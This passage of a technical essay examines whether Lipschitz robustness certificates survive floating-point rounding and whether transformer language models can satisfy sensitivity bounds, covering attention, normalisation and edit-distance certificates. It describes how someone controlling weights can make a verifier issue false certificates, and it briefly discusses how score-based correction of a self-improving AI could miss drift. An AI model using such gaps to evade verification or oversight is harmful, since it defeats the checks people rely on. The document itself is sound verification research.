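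### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

The corrected certifier still did not account for rounding in the network, the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a computed output can jump when the input barely changes. For example, if a program rounds to whole numbers, 0.4999 becomes 0 and 0.5001 becomes 1, so an input change of 0.0002 changes the output by 1. The ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the two inputs get closer to 0.5 from either side, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound it.

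Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a running network contradict a verifier's result. They found pairs of images that the network classified differently, even though a complete verifier had ruled out any change of prediction. They tested five implementations of the same convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. The rounding errors differed, so a pair that contradicted the verifier on one implementation might not do so on another. Anyone proving a property of a network therefore has to specify which implementation the proof covers.

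They altered the brightness of their starting photographs to bring them close to the limit of what the verifier would accept. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports violations inside the certified radii of unaltered test images as well.

Murray then asked whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. For three normally trained networks, they usually were in practice. Murray found inputs whose certificates were contradicted because of rounding, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual radii, restricted to test images and other images with ordinary pixel values, found no contradictions. This may be because most test images pass the check with room to spare. Jin and colleagues did find contradictions, but they searched inside each image's own certified radius.

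Someone who controls the weights can remove that protection. Murray built a version of the MNIST network with the same Lipschitz constants but rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3, and Murray showed that 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray showed that 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total. These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed others.

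Murray's repair adds an explicit allowance for rounding. In simplified form, an image passes only if

computed margin > Lε + E(x) + E(ball),

where L bounds how fast the exact margin can change and ε is the radius. The term E(x) bounds the rounding error at the image, and E(ball) bounds it at every input within the radius. The proof goes from the computed margin to the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound there, and returns to the computed margin at the changed image. On the altered networks, the new check certifies nothing at the usual radii.

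The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, using 32-bit numbers. "Measured" means that Murray also ran the network at higher precision to obtain tighter error bounds:

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
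| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |

The drop for CIFAR-10 is severe because the rounding allowance grows with the norm of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs have much larger norms relative to the radius that Murray wanted to certify. Network size does not explain the drop, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses only about one point.

Low precision makes the problem worse. The bound on rounding error depends on the product nu, where n is the number of terms in a sum and u is the largest relative error of one operation. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, n is 3,072. With 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, so nu is about 0.0002. With Murray's 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹, so nu is 1.5 and the certifier rejects the network. It certified no inputs on any other network in that format either. Developers often train large models in bfloat16, another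 16-bit format, which has a larger u of 2⁻⁸.

These are worst-case bounds. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error considerably. Murray leaves that case to future work.

A certificate for a network trained in low precision can still be valid if it uses an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, computed from the final stored weights. This applies even to a design such as LipNeXt, which keeps its matrices only approximately orthogonal between corrections. The certificate must also account for rounding errors when the network runs.

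### Which premises leave room for error

In both fields, a false premise did the most damage when something pushed the system towards the place where the premise failed. In adaptive control, the disturbance and the adjustment rule did this without anyone intending it. With the certifiers, someone had to choose the weights or search for inputs near a boundary. The other important difference is that the effects of a small error accumulate for as long as an adaptive controller runs, whereas a certifier handles each image separately, so an error on one does not affect the next.

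Several of the guarantees in earlier sections tolerate a calculable amount of error in their assumptions. If the gains in a feedback loop multiply to 0.8, the small-gain theorem still applies if one gain is less than 25% higher than expected. A compact proof already includes measured errors in its bound.

Even a small violation of monotonicity can break the guarantee when the number of changes is unlimited. If each harmless-looking addition to a malicious file lowers its score by 0.001 instead of leaving it unchanged, a thousand additions lower it by 1. Limiting the number of additions would restore a bound, but that limit would be another premise to check.

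Good performance is weak evidence that a margin is large enough. The output in Rohrs and colleagues' simulation looked settled while the gain was drifting towards instability, and Murray's altered network was almost as accurate as the original. Measuring or bounding the quantity that uses up the margin gives more useful evidence. For the scalar plant, an engineer would measure the lags, show that they are shorter than 0.038 seconds for every a up to 10, and confirm that k never passes 20. For a classifier, someone would compute upper bounds on the norms and show that the assumed rounding rules match the chip that runs the network. Murray has not yet covered fused operations or specialised low-precision hardware.

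Beren Millidge's proposal to correct an AI system after each round of self-improvement would need similar evidence. Developers would be adjusting billions of weights using far fewer scores, so many different changes to the weights could leave every score the same. If the scores had a small, persistent bias, repeated correction might move the model a long way in directions the scores do not measure. This is only an analogy with Åström's line of equally good gains, since nobody has shown that language models drift in this way. To rule out such drift, developers would need to identify an internal quantity that tracks it and prove a limit below which behaviour stays acceptable, like the limit of 188 for the scalar plant.

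## Whether capable language models can satisfy a sensitivity bound

Even a guarantee that tolerates small errors in its premise is useless if no capable model can satisfy that premise. Most language models already satisfy the limit on serial depth, but a Lipschitz bound is much harder to satisfy. Hu and colleagues built their 2-billion-parameter image classifier without attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from other words when it processes each word.

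### Why attention has no finite constant

A transformer represents each token as a vector. An attention layer gives every token a weighted average of the vectors in the text, with weights that depend on dot products between pairs of vectors. Learned matrices adjust the vectors first, but the problem already appears in one dimension without any matrices. The output for token i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = e^(xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ e^(xᵢxₖ).

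Suppose a text has three tokens with values 0, 100 and −100. The first token's dot products are all zero, so the layer weights the three values equally and outputs 0 for that token. If that token's value rises to 0.01, its dot products become 0.0001, 1 and −1, the weights become 24%, 67% and 9%, and the output rises to 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite sensitivity bound that holds for all inputs. In a simple layer where each token is a single number and all weights are 1, the output for a token with value 0 changes with that value at a rate of 1/N plus the variance of all N values. For three tokens with values 0, s and −s, the rate is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which grows without limit as s increases.

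In practice, transformers normalise the vectors before they reach attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that this keeps every vector within some radius R that depends only on the network's weights. They prove that, within this radius, the constant of an attention layer is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix applied to the vectors being averaged, and A combines the matrices used in the dot products. If both matrices have norm 1 and R is 10, the limit for 1,000 tokens is about 11,000 for a single layer.

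Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, can also magnify small differences between inputs. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), making the difference between them a thousand times larger. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that layer normalisation has no finite sensitivity bound, because its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

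Kim and colleagues state that the slope of a normalisation step is bounded. This is probably because software usually adds a small number to the variance before dividing by its square root. If that number is 10⁻⁵, the steepest slope is about 316. But 24 normalisation steps could still contribute a factor of 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, to a bound that multiplies the layers' constants.

### Replacing the parts

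Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance. In one dimension, this makes Pᵢⱼ proportional to e^(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²). If the tokens have values 0, 100 and −100, the two distant tokens get almost no weight, so moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by 0.01. The full version must apply the same matrix to both vectors in each comparison, or the constant can again be infinite.

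The bound for this kind of attention still grows with the length of the text, roughly as √N log N for Euclidean distance, where N is the number of tokens. For one attention head of width 64 with weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 74 for 1,000 tokens and 5,400 for a million.

The change did little harm to performance in a small test. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict text one character at a time, using a fixed learning rate. The best test loss was 1.017 with standard attention and 1.008 with distance-based attention. When they also divided each attention layer by its proved bound, the best loss was 1.029, but that model needed 16 layers, twice as many as the best standard model. They bounded only the attention layers, so the result does not show how bounding the whole model would affect its loss.

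Early attempts with images were less encouraging. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing distance-based attention to have a low Lipschitz constant leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Lipschitz transformers did no better than Lipschitz residual networks on small photographs.

Qi and colleagues instead rescale the vectors in each comparison to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them and cannot exceed 1. The resulting sensitivity bound grows as the square of the number of tokens. They also replace layer normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The Lipschitz constant of this step is very close to 1.

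Residual connections need changing too. Each can double the bound even if its layer has a constant of 1, so 24 of them allow a factor of almost 17 million. Qi and colleagues multiply the layer's output by a learned number that starts at 0.1 or 0.2. With 0.1, the factor for 24 layers is about 10. However, they use these changes to stabilise training, and they enforce the bound only at its start.

### A bound of 10 and a bound of 10²⁶⁴

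Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the bound in force throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and replaced each residual connection with a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N)x + (1/N) × block(x),

where N is the number of layers. This average has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. They also divided the dot products in attention by the width d instead of the usual √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 when its input vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.

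They limited the singular values of the weight matrices after every training step. With a limit of 2, spectral normalisation turns singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 into 2, 0.5 and 0.25. Another method, capping, is designed to reduce only the values above the limit, giving 2, 1 and 0.5. Capping works well with the Muon optimiser because each Muon update has a known maximum size.

The constraint did not worsen a small model's predictions. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a sensitivity bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned.

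Newhouse and colleagues then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of tokens in unseen text that the model predicted correctly:

| Method | Limit on weight norms | Proved bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
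| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.047, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a uniform choice among about 156 tokens. For the baseline, the number is 27. The model in the last row matched the baseline but was trained on four times as much text.

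A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful. If the model's preferred token leads by 10, the certified radius is at most about 10⁻²⁶³. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers only the original text.

Even a bound of 10 is too weak to certify a change of one word. The vectors for two unrelated words can easily be 1.4 apart on the scale that Newhouse and colleagues use, so the bound allows the output to move by 14. In that model, the output scores have a root-mean-square size of at most about 8, so no two outputs can be more than 16 apart anyway.

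The bound is huge because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, so it does not show that the model is extremely sensitive. For example, suppose a model has 24 blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of 256, and each block's output is averaged with its input, with a weight of 1/24 on the output. Each block then multiplies the bound by about 11.6, so the total is nearly 4 × 10²⁵. In a real transformer, the bound for attention also increases with the size of the activations, and the calculation has to allow those to grow from layer to layer.

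Across 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a sensitivity bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests the bound is very loose, but small activations on ordinary text do not rule out high sensitivity on unusual inputs.

A rough argument also suggests that capability does not require an enormous constant. Suppose that changing one word should turn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "yes" into odds of 99 to 1 against. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" then has to change by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. If the vectors for the old and new words are 1.4 apart, a slope of about 6.6 is enough. A bound of 10 allows that slope, so the low accuracy of the model with that bound may be due more to enforcing it layer by layer than to the bound itself.

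### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Better constants for individual parts lower the total bound only slightly. Softmax, the function that turns dot products into weights, has a constant of 1/2, although earlier papers often used 1. Replacing 1 with 1/2 in each of 12 attention layers would divide the total bound by only 4,096. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports measured values of 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so there is almost no room to lower the constant further.

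Methods that analyse all the layers together could tighten the bound much more, since they can exclude combinations of worst cases that never occur together. But they require solving a large optimisation problem, and Newhouse and colleagues leave them to future work.

A local bound covers only inputs near a given text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes one by Yudin and colleagues that depends on how concentrated each token's attention is. The softmax has a local slope of 0.5 when a token's attention weights on two others are 0.5 each, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Yudin and colleagues also penalise this slope during training.

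Castin and colleagues measured the local sensitivity of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2. On real text, sensitivity grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the input length, so making the text 100 times longer roughly tripled it. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, sensitivity grew as √n, so the same increase in length multiplied it by 10.

These measurements are evidence that real text is far from the worst case, but a certificate needs a bound that holds everywhere within the radius. Computing one also requires tracking how the region of possible values expands from one layer to the next. Havens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, obtained useful certificates this way for image transformers with unmodified attention. The method requires a separate calculation for every input, so it gives no guarantee for prompts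 that nobody has checked.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. No later language model seems to have improved on the combination of accuracy and proved bound that Newhouse and colleagues achieved.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Two photographs separated by a small Euclidean distance usually look alike, but text has no equally convenient measure of similarity. Changing one letter turns "The contract is now valid" into "The contract is not valid". "Doctors advise against smoking" and "Physicians say you shouldn't light up" mean almost the same thing but have no words in common.

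Measuring distances between word vectors does not solve this problem. A certified radius smaller than the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour covers no other text, only vectors that don't correspond to any word. A radius large enough to cover replacing one word with another may also cover a replacement that reverses the meaning.

Measuring distance in edits has the same drawback. A certified radius of one edit around "The contract is now valid" also covers "The contract is not valid", so even the smallest possible radius produces the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers.

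An edit certificate can still be useful for tasks where a single edit rarely changes the right answer. For example, changing one letter seldom turns a news story about sport into one about business.

### Certificates that count edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies text classifiers against typing errors. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

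Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies one convolution, adds up the results across the text and computes a score for each class. The most that one edit can change the sequence of vectors depends on the longest character vector and the greatest distance between any two. The convolution and the final scoring step can each magnify that change by up to a factor determined by the weights. Multiplying the limit on the initial change by these two factors gives G, the most that one edit can change the margin between two classes. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down to a whole number. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, one or two edits cannot change the prediction.

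The table gives the results for each data set in the setting that certified the most texts against one edit, in per cent. The last column shows accuracy when an attacker may make two edits:

| Task | Accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | Under attack, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
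| Fake news | 98.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

The fake-news figures come from only 50 texts, and the others from 1,000 each. Certification took about 1 to 20 milliseconds per text. Trying every possible edit took seconds or minutes for a radius of one, and was too slow for a radius of two.

The constraint greatly reduced accuracy even in these tiny networks. On SST-2, networks trained normally reached 86–89% accuracy but had no certified guarantees, while the constrained networks reached 63–67%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 56%.

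Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Transformers usually read tokens of several characters, so one typing error can change how the tokenizer splits a word, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for tokenization. Transformers that read single characters do poorly on some classification tasks. Attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Random deletion avoids all three. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to text by randomly deleting parts of the input, classifying many shortened copies, and taking a vote. Suppose each word is deleted with probability p. After r edits, the chance that every edited word is deleted is at least pʳ, and in that case the classifier receives the same input as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change any class's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ, so the prediction stays the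 same if the winner's lead exceeds 2(1 − pʳ).

With p = 0.9 and votes of 90% and 10%, this simple argument certifies four edits. The underlying classifier can be any model, including a transformer, but it has to decide from about one word in ten. That may be enough to recognise an article's topic but not to follow an instruction.

### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

If low-sensitivity transformers could not represent the functions that language requires, better training would not help. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove a result in the other direction. They separate the token being processed, x, from its context, the set of vectors y that it attends to. Their attention layer subtracts a multiple of the usual weighted average:

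x − η × (the average of Ay, with weights proportional to e^(x·Ay)).

The average is the gradient of a convex function of x. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ay‖², the step never increases the distance between two values of x. In the three-token example with values 0, 10 and −10, and A = 1, the largest allowed η is 0.02. With that η and a fixed context, the slope at x = 0 is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33. Standard attention on the same context has a slope of 66.7.

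Furuya and colleagues prove that networks made from such layers can approximate any single-output function of a token and its context whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the token and finite in the context. The result holds for any number of tokens, provided their vectors lie in a bounded region.

The theorem leaves the practical question open because it allows any depth and width. It does not estimate how large a network would have to be for language, or show that training would find the right weights. The networks also begin and end with linear maps whose norms the design does not limit. The theorem applies only to networks that satisfy the overall bound, so a developer training a network of this design would still have to enforce or check that bound.

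### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to train a sensitivity-bounded language model that predicts text as well as an unconstrained model of the same size, and to prove a useful certificate for it under a distance that tracks meaning. Researchers would need to fix the distance before training. They could collect pairs of texts that people judge to mean the same thing and pairs that differ in some decisive way, and require the distance to be small for the first group and large for the second. They would then report the share of prompts that the model answers correctly with a certified radius large enough to cover the paraphrases.

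Finding a suitable distance between texts may be the hardest part. An edit distance could give little weight to swapping synonyms and a lot to adding "not", but the right weights depend on the context. Replacing "may" with "must" hardly matters in casual conversation, but can change the meaning of a contract. A neural network could learn the distance from examples, but someone would then have to show that the learned distance works on other texts.

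An experiment requiring less compute would hold the proved bound at 10 and train models of increasing size on the same text. Newhouse and colleagues trained their small and large models on different texts, so their results do not show whether the loss of accuracy comes from size, depth or harder text. If the accuracy gap between constrained and unconstrained models narrowed with size, the constraint would look compatible with capability.

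A widening gap would be evidence against that way of enforcing the bound, but a better design might still succeed. Stronger evidence that capable models cannot satisfy the bound would be pairs of texts that are close under the chosen distance but need sharply different answers. A model of any architecture would have to exceed the bound to answer both correctly.
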